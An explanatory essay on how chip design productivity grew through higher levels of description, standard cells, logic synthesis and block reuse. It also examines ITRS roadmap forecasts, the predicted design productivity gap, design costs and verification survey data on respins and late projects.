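Most of the growth in design productivity came from letting engineers describe circuits in less detail. At each stage, software or a library of ready-made circuits supplied the details they left out. The resulting circuits were often larger or slower than those an expert could have designed by hand, but a team could complete far more circuitry.

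Take a small filter that smooths a stream of 8-bit measurements by averaging the latest four. It needs 32 flip-flops, which store one bit each, to hold the four numbers, and 25 one-bit adders to sum them. Dividing by four takes no extra circuitry, because the engineer can ignore the last two bits of the sum. At a typical 24 transistors per flip-flop and 28 per adder, the filter has about 1,500 transistors. Its description shrinks roughly as follows:

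| Level | What the engineer supplies | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn layout | Every shape on every layer of the chip | Several thousand shapes |
| Transistor schematic | Every transistor and its connections | 1,500 symbols |
| Standard cells | Adder and flip-flop cells and their connections | 57 cells |
| RTL | What each register holds after each clock tick | 5 lines of code |
| Reusable block | The name of a finished filter and its connections | 1 line of code |
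| High-level synthesis | The calculation, and how often a result must appear | 3 lines of code |

### Layout, schematics and standard cells

In the 1970s, Intel's engineers designed circuits with pencil and paper, transistor by transistor, and draftsmen turned the drawings into layouts (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, 2016). Computers stored the shapes and helped to check them, but people decided where each one went. At Lattin's 1979 estimate of five to ten devices a day, drawing all 1,500 transistors of the filter separately would take at least 150 working days. Drawing one adder and one flip-flop and copying them was much quicker.

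Working by hand gave engineers complete control over their circuits. Intel's early processors used a technology called NMOS, in which a gate works only if its transistors have the right relative strengths. Engineers sized each transistor individually and invented tricky structures that fit more circuitry into the same area. These custom circuits made it hard to move to a simpler description. In the mid-1970s Intel built a simulator that worked with standard gates, and the designers of the 8086 processor converted their schematics for it, but the attempt failed because the standard gates did not match the chip's unusual circuits.

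Schematic capture, in which engineers draw circuit diagrams on a screen, spread in the early 1980s. EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Cadence, Synopsys, and Mentor Graphics* (2024) associates this period with the companies Daisy, Mentor and Valid. The software took over the record-keeping by producing a netlist from the diagram, which other programs could simulate or compare with the layout. Engineers still had to choose and connect the components, so they kept most of their control over the design but had to describe almost as much as before. Even so, according to *Design Automation Technology Roadmap* (2015), the graphics were so attractive that for a while they seemed likely to displace text-based hardware languages.

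Standard cells saved much more work. Engineers picked ready-drawn gates from a library instead of choosing the size and position of each transistor, and software placed and wired the gates. Intel adopted this method for much of the 386 processor, which it began in 1982 and launched in 1985. TimberWolf, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, placed the cells using simulated annealing. It repeatedly moves cells at random and keeps the changes that improve the layout. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement, but it accepts fewer of these as it runs.

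A change in manufacturing made the loss of control easier to accept. The 386 used CMOS, whose gates work correctly over a wide range of transistor sizes. Gelsinger and colleagues note that clever transistor sizing therefore helped much less than it had with NMOS. The team still laid out the most demanding parts by hand, including the circuits for 32-bit arithmetic and the connections at the edge of the chip. Automating the rest gave the layout specialists more time for these parts.

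Gajski (2004), a design researcher at the University of California, Irvine, put standard cells near the top of a list of the field's successes. In his view, they ended the era when everyone was a layout designer.

### RTL and logic synthesis

Engineers first used RTL to check circuits, and only later to create them. In 1978 Intel's engineers worked out what the transistor schematics of the 8087 arithmetic chip did, then wrote a program that modelled the chip. For the 286, launched in 1982, they wrote the RTL first and translated it into schematics by hand. They then simulated both versions and compared the signals on every clock tick, which was laborious. On the 386, software translated the RTL for most of the control logic. For the 486, launched in 1989, the team aimed to go from RTL to layout automatically, with no hand-drawn schematics.

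This took about a decade, and Gelsinger and colleagues describe it as the usual pattern. At each level, engineers built tools for checking first because they found it the most painful task, and automatic translation to the level below came much later.

With RTL, engineers no longer have to choose the gates or track exactly when each signal changes between clock ticks. They can ignore that timing only if the whole chip follows a common clock that is slow enough for all signals to settle before the next tick. This rule lets one group of engineers check what the circuit does while another makes sure it is fast enough.

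Logic synthesis software chooses the gates, so an engineer can write "a + b" in RTL without specifying what kind of adder to build. In the simplest kind, each bit waits for the carry from the bit before it. Other adders work out several carries at once, which is faster but takes more gates. The software can choose the small adder for a slow clock and a larger one for a fast clock. It also simplifies the logic around the adder. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" needs three gates, but the equivalent "a and (b or c)" needs only two.

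Intel wanted these tools so that it could build larger processors without a much larger team. Albert Yu, who managed the microprocessor division, thought new tools were the only way to keep developing a new processor every two years. About 100 people designed the 486, which had over four times as many transistors as the 386. Gelsinger and colleagues recall doubts about whether Intel could afford, find, train and manage the much bigger team the old methods would have required. They took part in this work, so they may overstate how much the tools achieved, but they describe the same problem that the industry warned about in its roadmaps a decade later.

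IBM moved to register-transfer level (RTL) design before the rest of the industry. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that designers of the 3081 mainframe in the early 1980s specified its logic at this level and used software to prove that the gates matched the specification, so they didn't have to repeat their functional tests on the gates. Simulating only the state at the end of each clock cycle was also 10 to 100 times faster than following every signal change. The rest of the industry caught up after 1987, when Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and others founded Synopsys to sell automatic synthesis. The roadmap's productivity series dates the RTL method to 1990.

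Chips designed at higher levels of description lost some speed, density and power efficiency. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors for 2001 acknowledges that early automatic methods for synthesising and laying out blocks left substantial quality "on the table". IBM's designers learned to write RTL in a style that steered the synthesis software towards the structure they wanted, which put back some of the detail that RTL was supposed to remove. IBM used a highly automated process to design chips of up to 40 million gates for its customers, but in the 1990s it returned to custom layout for its own processors to reach clock rates of a gigahertz.

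### Reusable blocks

Synthesis saves engineers from describing the gates in a new circuit. With a reusable block, they don't have to describe the inside of the circuit at all. If someone has already designed a suitable filter, the engineer only has to name it, connect it and check that it works with the rest of the chip.

The engineer loses the ability to tailor the circuit. A filter meant for many customers may handle 16-bit numbers and averages of any length, so a team that only needs to average four 8-bit numbers may waste area and power. The team also has to accept the filter's way of exchanging data or add circuits that convert data between the filter and the rest of the chip.

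The industry took up reuse unevenly. The roadmap's productivity series dates the reuse of small blocks to 1997 and of large blocks to 1999, but the 2003 edition of the ITRS said that reuse had "not yet permeated the system design process". Both can be true if the series dates each method from when leading companies could use it. In that case, an average team probably got the benefit several years later, and the productivity figures for the late 1990s are too high for the industry as a whole.

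### The roadmap's list of gains

The table lists the productivity gains behind the roadmap's cost model. The last two rows were forecasts when the list appeared in 2001.

| Year | Improvement | Gain | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL method (starting point) | | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing | 38.9% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who handle a block from RTL to layout | 63.6% | 9,090 |
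| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks (2,500 to 74,999 gates) | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks (75,000 to 1 million gates) | 38.9% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 63.6% | 91,000 |
| 2003 | "Intelligent testbench" for verification | 37.5% | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Electronic system-level design, above RTL | 60% | 200,000 |

The filter's 1,500 transistors count as about 370 gates. At 240 working days a year, one designer would have needed about 22 days to design the filter at the 1990 rate and one day at the 2001 rate. Both rates are averages over a whole chip, so they include a share of the layout and checking.

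Small-block reuse gave by far the largest single gain, 4.4-fold, which exceeded the 3.7-fold gain from all the improvements up to 2001 that did not involve reuse. The list takes the RTL method as its starting point, so it leaves out the original gain from logic synthesis and can't be used to judge whether reuse mattered more than the earlier move from drawing gates to writing code.

Successive productivity gains multiply, so adding their percentages is misleading. Electronic Design's *Virtualization Innovations Drive Cost Optimization* adds them over a longer version of the list, which includes some later improvements, and credits reuse with 580% and better tools and methods with 336%. Multiplied instead, the gains are much closer, at about 18-fold for reuse and 14-fold for tools and methods. The 14-fold figure also includes a doubling from filling chips with identical processor cores, which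 is really a form of reuse. Counting it as reuse changes the totals to 37-fold and 7-fold. On this reading, copying finished circuits raised productivity far more than better software for creating new ones.

One of the gains came from reorganising people's work. The roadmap attributes a gain of 63.6% in 1995 to the "tall, thin engineer", who can take a block from RTL to layout. Yet Gelsinger and colleagues associate the tall, thin designer with the 1980s, and report that chip engineers have since become highly specialised. If so, the industry may have later lost some of this gain, but no edition of the list includes a deduction for it.

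### Forecasts that slipped

The table tracks the forecasts through later editions of the roadmap, giving the year in which each edition forecast that an improvement would arrive. An executable specification is a description of the whole system that software can turn into a design and check automatically.

| Edition | Intelligent testbench | System-level design automation | Executable specification |
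|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2003 | not listed | not listed |
| 2003 | 2003 | not listed | not listed |
| 2005 | 2011 | 2017–19 | 2017–19 |
| 2007 | 2011 | 2019 | 2021 |
| 2009 | 2011 | 2019 | 2021 |
| 2011 | 2012 | 2023 | 2025 |

The intelligent testbench was supposed to divide a design into pieces that software could verify, run the right tools on each piece and keep track of the results. In the 2005 edition of the ITRS, the planners renamed the 2003 entry "RTL functional verification tool suite" and moved the intelligent testbench to 2011. They described the 2011 testbench as similar to the tool suite but with automatic division of the design, which they had originally forecast for 2003. Automatic division was therefore at least eight years late, but the planners left the 2003 figure of 125,000 gates unchanged.

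The forecast for 2005 changed in a similar way. Electronic system-level design was meant to let engineers describe hardware and software together at a level above RTL. The 2007 edition of the ITRS lists the same entry as "transactional modeling", with the same date and the same gain of 60%. Transactional models represent communication between blocks as complete messages, without specifying the signals on each clock tick. They are useful for simulation, but engineers still need a way to turn them into circuits.

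The planners seem to have kept the productivity curve and changed the explanation for it. Kahng and colleagues, who describe the model's gains as "forecast or calibrated", point out that in the model, design costs stay under control only if each innovation arrives on time. Nobody seems to have checked the figures closely between editions, either. The 2003, 2005 and 2009 editions all put average growth since 1990 at 39.6% a year, although their tables imply about 30%, 30% and 35%. The figures of 125,000 and 200,000 gates are therefore poor evidence of what engineers achieved in 2003 and 2005.

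### High-level synthesis

With high-level synthesis, also called behavioural synthesis, engineers describe a calculation in a language such as C or C++ and leave the clock ticks to the software. For the filter, they would write a function that adds four numbers and divides by four, and say how often they need a result. The software then makes three linked decisions:

- how many adders and other units to build
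- on which clock tick each operation happens
- which unit performs each operation

If the filter has to produce a result on every tick, the software builds enough adders to do all three additions at once. If a result every three ticks is enough, it can build one adder and use it three times, with some extra logic to store the partial sum and select the next number. To make the same change in RTL, an engineer would have to rewrite the code. Adders are so small that the extra logic might cancel the saving here, but sharing a large unit such as a multiplier can make a block much smaller. The code for this filter is hardly shorter than the RTL, so the main advantage is that an engineer can try several designs quickly.

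In 2003 the roadmap's planners hoped that software would generate RTL from a higher-level description by about 2004 and divide a system between hardware and software by about 2007. In the 2009 edition of the ITRS, they wrote that efficient behavioural synthesis was "not yet realized", although researchers had worked on it for more than a decade.

The method did better on calculations that apply the same steps to a long stream of data. The 2003 edition reports some commercial success with tools that left a program's control structure on a processor and moved the heavy data processing into a dedicated circuit. The planners estimated that this could cut running time by up to 90–95%. Calculations of this kind, such as video compression and radio signal processing, suit high-level synthesis because the order of the operations is mostly known in advance and the software has many acceptable ways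 to schedule them.

High-level synthesis is much less suited to control logic. A circuit that manages a processor's memory has to respond to events in an unpredictable order, often on an exact clock tick. The engineer has to specify those ticks anyway, so a language that hides them helps little. Ordinary C also describes operations one after another on a single large memory, whereas fast hardware performs many operations at once and keeps its data in many small memories. Engineers often have to restructure a program before the software can turn it into a good circuit, which takes much of the same skill as writing RTL.

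The output of high-level synthesis is also harder to check. Logic synthesis usually keeps the registers that the engineer wrote, so software can compare the RTL with the gates one register at a time. This comparison let IBM trust its RTL without testing the gates again. High-level synthesis creates many of the registers itself, and these have no counterpart in the original program. A small correction to the program may also change which operations run in which clock cycle and alter much of the circuit, which is a serious problem shortly before tape-out.

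Reuse probably also weakened demand for high-level synthesis, which saves the most effort on new circuits. Companies could already buy many common functions as finished blocks. A team that needs a standard video decoder, for example, can buy one more easily than it can generate one.

In 2025 and 2026, high-level synthesis was an established specialist method. AMD, Cadence and Siemens sell tools for it, and engineers use them mainly for video, wireless communication and the arithmetic in AI chips. Engineers still usually describe new logic in RTL. Even the AI agent that Krishna and colleagues tested wrote its processor core in RTL.

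### More output or less waiting

Some of these improvements let an engineer complete more circuitry in a day, while others reduce the time people spend waiting for someone or something else. Logic synthesis and reuse mainly raise output, and a company doesn't have to use the extra output to finish earlier. Less waiting is more likely to shorten a project, but only if the rest of the project was waiting too.

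In-house placement and routing did some of both. According to the 2011 edition of the ITRS, the improvement was to move automated layout from the chip manufacturer to the design team. A team that sends its netlist to another company has to wait for the layout, and may have to wait again after each correction. Engineers who handle a block from RTL to layout avoid similar delays within their company, because they don't have to hand it to a colleague who may be busy.

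Better checking can prevent much longer waits. Intel's engineers found most of the signal paths that limited the 286's clock rate only after the first chips came back from the factory. Intel then developed software to find such paths in the schematic, and used it on the 386. IBM's simulations for the 3081 found 84% of logic design problems before anyone built the hardware, and by 2000 its standard was above 96%. Each problem found earlier removes a reason for a respin, but gates per designer-year barely reflects this benefit.

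Early models let people start work sooner. For its Power4 processor, IBM wrote a model in C and C++ that was ready a year before the detailed hardware description, so the verification team could begin preparing its tests. Virtual prototypes let programmers run their software on a simulated chip before the real one exists. Electronic Design cites an estimate by the market research firm IBS that a three-month hardware delay costs $12.5 million if 200 software engineers are on the project. That is the engineers' full cost for three months, at $250,000 a year each, so the estimate assumes they get nothing useful done while they wait. The 2011 roadmap credits virtual prototypes with a fourfold rise in software productivity and no rise in hardware productivity, even though their main purpose is to let programmers start earlier.

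## Did the predicted gap stop the industry?

Chip companies kept moving to new process nodes after 1997 and filling the extra space with working circuits. In his 2013 talk *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, Foster concluded that the industry "never felt the effects" of the gap. Many engineers and executives would have disagreed, because they complained about expensive projects and overstretched tools, and some companies stayed on older nodes. Both views can be partly right, because a company can use every transistor on a chip without designing each one. It can fill the space with memory, copies of one circuit, or blocks from earlier chips and outside suppliers.

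### Foster's evidence

Foster was the chief verification scientist at Mentor Graphics, a design software company now part of Siemens. He drew on surveys of chip projects. According to Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, the average share of new logic in a design fell by 34% between 2007 and 2012, while the share of blocks from outside suppliers rose by 69%. A later Siemens white paper, *Out of the verification crisis*, credits better design automation and the market in reusable blocks with averting the crisis.

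Staffing figures support Foster's case. The white paper reports that the average project's peak number of design engineers rose by only 32% between 2007 and 2020. If chips had grown by 40% a year and productivity by 20%, as in the warning Foster cites, teams would have needed to grow more than sevenfold over those 13 years:

**(1.40 ÷ 1.20)¹³ ≈ 7.4**

So either productivity grew much faster than 20% a year or the average chip grew much more slowly than 40%. The staffing figures don't show which.

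The average also includes many small projects. *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2017) shows that the average project had fewer than 12 design engineers at its peak, and that only about 20% of projects had more than 500 million gates. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, a manager at the design software company Cadence said that staff numbers were still rising on leading-edge chips. Verification teams also grew much faster than design teams, and Foster warned in 2013 that a verification gap was opening.

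Foster said in 2017 that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, which is about 50% a year if the data end in 2013, the date of their latest source. This is his most striking number but also his weakest, because his chart compares the number of electronic engineers with the number of transistors produced. That count presumably includes every copy of every chip, so a phone processor that sells 100 million units would count 100 million times, although engineers designed it once. Much of the growth may therefore reflect higher sales and more memory.

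Foster also changed his description of the gap. In slides that cite survey data from 2008, he assumed annual growth of 58% in the number of transistors a factory could make, 41% in the amount of logic engineers could design and 25% in the amount they could verify. In 2017 he said that automation and reuse had "closed" the gap. This implies that the gap once existed, so the title of his 2013 talk goes further than his own account.

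### What engineers complained about

People in the industry said they felt the gap. In 2006 John Chilton, an executive at Synopsys, told a conference that it was still growing. McGrath (2006) reported in *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP* that Chilton heard fewer fears that chips wouldn't work or be fast enough. The main problem had become the time and resources needed to finish them.

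Twelve years later, engineers from Texas Instruments, ARM, Broadcom and Nvidia described a similar problem on a panel covered by SemiWiki, a trade site. Layout tools gave good results only on blocks of about 1 million to 3 million instances (individual placed cells). One panellist wanted blocks of 20 million to 30 million. On a chip with 100 million instances, that would reduce the number of blocks from at least 33 to about 5, and engineers would spend much less time dividing the chip and setting timing limits for each block. Cadence, which sells layout tools, organised the panel, but the complaints came from its customers.

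These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that some engineers felt the gap. They don't contradict the staffing data, because engineers on the largest chips could have been short of time while the average team hardly grew.

### Filling a chip without designing all of it

The ITRS anticipated in 2001 how companies would cope if productivity fell behind. Its planners modelled a one-square-centimetre chip and gave the design team a fixed ten designer-years to design it. They assumed, as in the roadmap's productivity figures, that memory took no effort and that reused logic took half as much as new logic. They then calculated how much of the chip the team could fill with logic at each process node.

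In 2001 the team could devote 20% of the chip to memory, 18% to new logic and 62% to reused logic, or it could devote 80% to memory and design all the logic in the remaining 20% from scratch. If productivity rose by only 42% at each node, about 95% of the chip would have to be memory by 2016, because the team would only have time to design enough logic to fill the other 5%. If productivity doubled at each node, the team would have as much choice as it did in 2001.

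A simpler calculation shows why. The planners expected five new nodes between 2001 and 2016. If each one doubles the number of transistors that fit, capacity grows 32-fold. Productivity that rises by 42% per node grows only 5.8-fold, so the share of the chip that the team can design falls by a factor of 5.5. The budget in 2001 was enough to cover about half the chip with new logic. The table shows how that share would change:

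| Productivity growth per node | Growth per year, with three years per node | Share of the chip the team can fill with new logic in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 12% | 9% |
| 77% | 21% | 27% |
| 100% | 26% | 50% |

The ITRS figure of 5% is lower than the 9% here, probably because the planners used detailed density forecasts instead of a simple doubling. The second row uses the historical growth rate of 21% a year from the 1997 roadmap. On the planners' three-year timetable, the 42% case assumed considerably slower growth than that historical rate. They may have assumed a new node every two years, which would make 42% per node equal to 19% a year. But a team would then need productivity growth of 41% a year to keep its freedom.

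A company can have reasons other than a shortage of designers to fill a chip with memory. Memory saves power because most of it is idle at any moment. The planners assumed that 10% of logic but only 0.4% of memory switches at a given clock tick. They calculated that, unless power management improved, the limits of a handheld organiser's battery would alone force designers to fill most of the chip with memory by 2016. Large memories can also make a processor faster by keeping data close to it.

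Copying is the second way to fill a chip. In the planners' processor model, a core stays at 20 to 25 million transistors while the number of cores doubles at each node. Engineers design and verify one core, then place more copies of it.

The roadmap's model organiser relies on copying even more. In 2001 it has four processor cores with 125,000 transistors each, plus 11.5 million transistors of other logic. The core content quadruples at each node and the other logic doubles. Five nodes later the logic consists of:

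**cores: 0.5 million × 4⁵ = 512 million transistors**

**other logic: 11.5 million × 2⁵ = 368 million transistors**

The 2001 targets give a total of 880 million transistors for a project in 2016. If the cores are all identical, copies of one small circuit grow from 4% of the logic in 2001 to 58% in 2016, when there are 4,096 of them. The logic that engineers have to design separately then grows about 32-fold instead of 73-fold. Much of the productivity gain that the planners called for could therefore come from placing the same core repeatedly.

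Chips did move in this direction, though not to thousands of cores in an organiser. In Foster's 2016 survey data, 49% of projects had at least two embedded processor cores and 16% had at least eight. Meta's MTIA 2i, a more recent example, has 64 copies of one processing element. But processors also contain circuits other than cores and memory. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, by Chan, Kahng and colleagues, estimated in 2014 that graphics, display, networking and bus circuits took up about 30% of a processor's area.

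The third way is to reuse blocks. Hamid wrote in *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless* (2012) that reused blocks made up more than 90% of the gates in some chips. He worked for a company that sells verification tools and was arguing that reuse had made verification the bottleneck, so he had a reason to pick extreme cases. But reuse also takes work, and Ron Collett of Numetrics, drawing on 1,200 projects at more than 35 companies, argued that companies underestimate how much (Design & Reuse, *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated*, 2007).

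Engineers probably design more original logic than they used to, although it makes up a smaller share of each chip. A Synopsys manager told Semiconductor Engineering in 2020 that a typical chip had gone from 20 blocks to 60 in ten years, while the reused share rose from half to 70%. The number of new blocks therefore rose from 10 to 18. In the survey data, the share of new logic fell by 34% from 2007 to 2012. If the average design grew by 40% a year, it became 5.4 times as large over those five years and contained about 3.5 times as much new logic.

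Reuse and copying helped companies fill their chips, but engineers also became better at designing new circuits, or at least designed more of them.

### The design capability gap

Another shortfall appeared around 2007. Kahng named it the design capability gap, which is easy to confuse with the productivity gap. According to his paper *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality*, factories could still print features small enough to fit twice as many transistors into the same area at each new process node, but density in leading products rose only 1.6-fold. Chan and colleagues, who had access to reports from Chipworks, a company that takes chips apart to study them, date the gap's start to 2008.

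The two gaps involve different limits. Suppose a new node could double a chip's transistors from 100 million to 200 million. If the engineers have time to design only 120 million, they face a productivity gap. If they have time to design all 200 million but can fit only 160 million on the chip, they face a capability gap. More engineers or more copied blocks would help with the first problem but wouldn't by themselves make room for the other 40 million transistors.

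The shortfall compounds, too. After three nodes, the available density is nearly twice what products achieve:

**(2 ÷ 1.6)³ ≈ 1.95**

Part of the cause is the way factories print very small features. When wires are too close together to print in one exposure, the factory has to split a layer between two or more masks, and the layout must follow extra rules so that the patterns line up. According to Kahng, moving a flip-flop from a 20 nm process to a 14 nm one would halve its area with extreme ultraviolet lithography, a finer printing method. Triple patterning, which uses three masks, would shrink it to 59% of its old area, and double patterning, which uses two, only to 84%.

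Safety margins also take up space. Transistors and wires vary slightly from one chip to another and wear out over time, so engineers use larger gates and wider spacing than an average chip would need. Kahng thought weaknesses in design methods and tools might matter more than printing. For example, if software predicts a circuit's behaviour too pessimistically, engineers add margins they don't need.

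The capability gap probably made the productivity gap smaller. With a new node every two years, a 1.6-fold increase in density per node is growth of 26% a year, compared with 41% for a doubling. On a chip of fixed area, engineers therefore had fewer extra transistors to design than the roadmaps had predicted, which weakens the claim that better tools and reuse saved the industry.

Engineers can regain some of the lost density, but it takes years. Kahng estimated in 2014 that better design techniques could shrink the wasted space in logic to 0.63 times its existing size over six years, equivalent to about one node of progress.

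Similar shortfalls appear at newer nodes. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that most chips moving to a 3 nm process would gain about 30% in density, although a test processor core gained 56%. According to figures in an informal post on the SemiWiki forum, Apple's phone chips became 1.67 times as dense between its 7 nm chip of 2018 and its 5 nm chip of 2021, which is close to Kahng's figure of 1.6.

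### What it costs to design a chip

If the gap mainly raised companies' costs, design budgets should have risen sharply. They have, but the most widely quoted figures exaggerate the rise. Many come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which put the cost of designing a large 2 nm chip at $725 million. Shilov explains in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that this includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which leaves $257 million for everything else. The estimate also assumes that the company develops everything from scratch rather than reusing blocks it already owns.

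Hardly any company works this way. Start-ups license what they can, and large companies already have blocks and software from earlier products. In 2014, when IBS projected costs of up to $300 million at the leading edge, Semiconductor Engineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* put real costs at $20 million to $50 million for companies with plenty of blocks to reuse. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) also rejects consultancies' published estimates as far too high.

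IBS itself seems to have cut some of its figures. The circuit-board supplier ALLPCB lists these changes, although it doesn't explain them:

| Process node | Earlier IBS estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $85 million | $51 million |
| 16/14 nm | $310 million | $106 million |
| 5 nm | $542 million | not given |

The cuts may partly reflect falling costs as engineers learn a new process and suppliers adapt their blocks to it. Either way, comparing revised figures for old nodes with first estimates for new ones is misleading. The first estimates rose 2.3-fold from 16/14 nm to 2 nm, but comparing the revised $106 million for 16/14 nm with the first estimate of $725 million for 2 nm gives a sevenfold increase. If the 2 nm figure later falls by the same proportion as the 16/14 nm one did, it will be about $250 million.

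The cost also depends on what a company counts as one design. In 2004 Gene Frantz of Texas Instruments called the figure of $20 million per product misleading, because developing a complex new chip architecture cost about $100 million (LaPedus, 2004, *Design costs for complex chip architectures reaching $100 million*). A company can use one architecture in several products, so both figures may be correct.

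Costs vary even more between kinds of chip. In *An Introduction to Semiconductor Economics*, Olofsson (2014) reports that the fairly simple Epiphany chips cost less than $3 million to design over three years. He thought it very likely that the most complex platforms, such as Apple's phone processors, had cost more than $1 billion in total. A company could learn very little about its own budget from an average of such projects.

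### Who still designs at the leading edge

High costs did push some companies away from the newest nodes. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering in 2014 that many companies, particularly in Europe, had dropped application processors and were concentrating on 65 nm and 55 nm chips. SemiAnalysis argued in 2022 that transistors were still getting cheaper at 5 nm and 3 nm, but only for companies that buy large numbers of wafers. A company with modest sales has to spread design and mask costs over too few chips.

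Companies that sell finished devices can afford to spend more on a chip. In the 2014 article, Drew Wingard of the chip company Sonics argued that no semiconductor company could recover $500 million spent on one chip, but that a device maker might if the chip raised sales of a $600 appliance by 10%. If the company already sold 10 million a year, a 10% increase would add $600 million in annual revenue, though only part of that would be profit.

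The number of leading-edge projects has still grown. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* plots IBS data on new designs from 2000, with a forecast to 2030. Most of the predicted growth is at 7 nm and below, even though IBS expects development costs to almost triple between 7 nm and 5 nm. TechInsights' *TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium* (2025) reported that new tape-outs at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, were still increasing with its 2 nm process. By July 2026 customers had taped out four times as many designs for that process as they had for 3 nm at the same stage, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*.

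A fourfold rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that design costs are preventing the development of advanced chips. It may overstate the trend somewhat, because the modest density gains at 3 nm gave customers a reason to stay on 5 nm, which would make 3 nm a low starting point. Tape-outs could also rise even while smaller companies drop out, because one large customer can tape out many designs, and a company that divides a processor into several smaller chips needs a tape-out for each.

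## Did chip projects get shorter?

Chip projects probably didn't get much shorter on average, but there seems to be no long-running public record of their length in months. The best public source is a survey of engineers that covers how many projects finish late, how many produce a working chip on the first attempt, and how many people they need. Most teams in the survey kept running late as chips grew, and companies added verification engineers much faster than design engineers.

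### How the survey works

Collett International ran the first two surveys, in 2002 and 2004, in the United States and Canada. Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, revived the series in 2007 and has run a survey every two years since 2010. Harry Foster designs the questions and analyses the answers, and Wilson Research Group carries out the survey. Foster kept Collett's wording wherever possible so he could compare the results.

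The 2004 survey had 201 participants, while the 2016 edition had 1,738 worldwide. Foster gives the 2016 edition a margin of error of ±2.36% at 95% confidence, but that figure covers all participants. Many of them work on FPGAs, programmable chips whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom only 320 worked on ordinary chips. For a result near 50%, a random sample of 320 has a margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points.

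The margin of error also doesn't account for differences between the people who answer and those who don't. Mentor sells verification tools, so it benefits if verification looks difficult. Foster tried to limit bias by leaving out the company's customer list and analysing the answers without regard to who gave them. But according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the lists used until 2022 included members of Verification Academy, the company's own training site.

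In 2024, Siemens began using a commercial sample provider to find participants, who must show that they have relevant experience. Siemens warns that results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. However, its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* on the 2024 edition still describes a sample drawn from industry lists, which conflicts with its other account of the change.

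### Late projects and respins

For about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured chips were good enough to go into production. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* put the figure at 32% and noted that the number of respins had not risen since 2012, although designs had become more complex. The rate then fell sharply. The later figures come from Siemens' *Part 12* (an article on the 2022 edition), Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

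| Edition | First-silicon success | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "most" |

Part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may come from the new recruitment method. The 2024 and 2026 editions used the same method, and the drop between them is too large to be chance. But the 2026 participants included many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the 2024 decline was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy their chips. If more of these newcomers are designing chips, the average can fall even if experienced teams do as well as before. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in 2026 used AI in verification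 beyond pilot projects, so early use of these tools did not prevent the decline.

A respin doesn't always mean a project has gone wrong. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A team that allows time for two respins and needs only one may finish early.

Logic errors are the leading cause of respins and accounted for about half of first-silicon failures in the 2022 edition, as SemiWiki reported. In 2020, 41% of respins involved analog circuit tuning, 11% safety features and 10% security features. One respin can have several causes, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Most logic errors were design mistakes, but engineers also often blamed specifications that were incomplete, wrong or changed during the project.

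Other data suggest that lateness is normal. McKinsey's *R&D that's on time and on budget?* reports that more than 80% of 1,600 chip projects were late, with an average overrun of about 30%. A project was almost as likely to overrun by 80% as to finish on time. McKinsey has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells planning tools for such projects, but its figure for late projects is not far above the survey's.

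However, whether a project is late depends on its planned length as well as its actual length. A team that takes 13 months on a 10-month plan is 30% late, while a team that takes 20 months on a 20-month plan is on time. The share of late projects could therefore stay at two thirds whether projects got longer, got shorter or stayed the same length. A steady share mainly shows that managers kept setting schedules their teams couldn't meet.

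Some of those schedules may have caused the delays. *I created the Verification Gap*, by Narayan and Symons, describes interviews with engineers and managers across the industry. Many said that tight intermediate deadlines had forced them to skip documentation and code reviews, and that they later lost time working out how the design was supposed to behave. The sample was not scientific, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

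### How many months projects take

The survey can't show how long it takes to design a chip of constant size. Its 2020 report compares each project with its original schedule but doesn't give project lengths in months. Even an average in months would mix the effect of better tools with the effect of larger chips.

Other claims about project duration conflict. In 2020 Semiconductor Engineering stated that design time had shortened while teams stayed about the same size, but it gave no durations. That June, the market research firm Semico reported that design cycles were getting longer (cited in Nenni, 2020, *Average Silicon Design Cost for SoCs Across all Geometries was $4.8M*).

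Figures from different years give a rough idea of how long chip projects took, but their definitions differ too much to show whether projects became somewhat longer or shorter. Design And Reuse's *Slump doesn't ease ASIC time-to-market pressures*, from around 2001, put the design cycle of the most complex custom chips at up to two years. DARPA's programme to speed up chip design, which Kahng and colleagues described in 2016, started from a baseline of 130 weeks, or two and a half years. Krishna and colleagues wrote in 2026 that bringing a leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months, including some work after tape-out.

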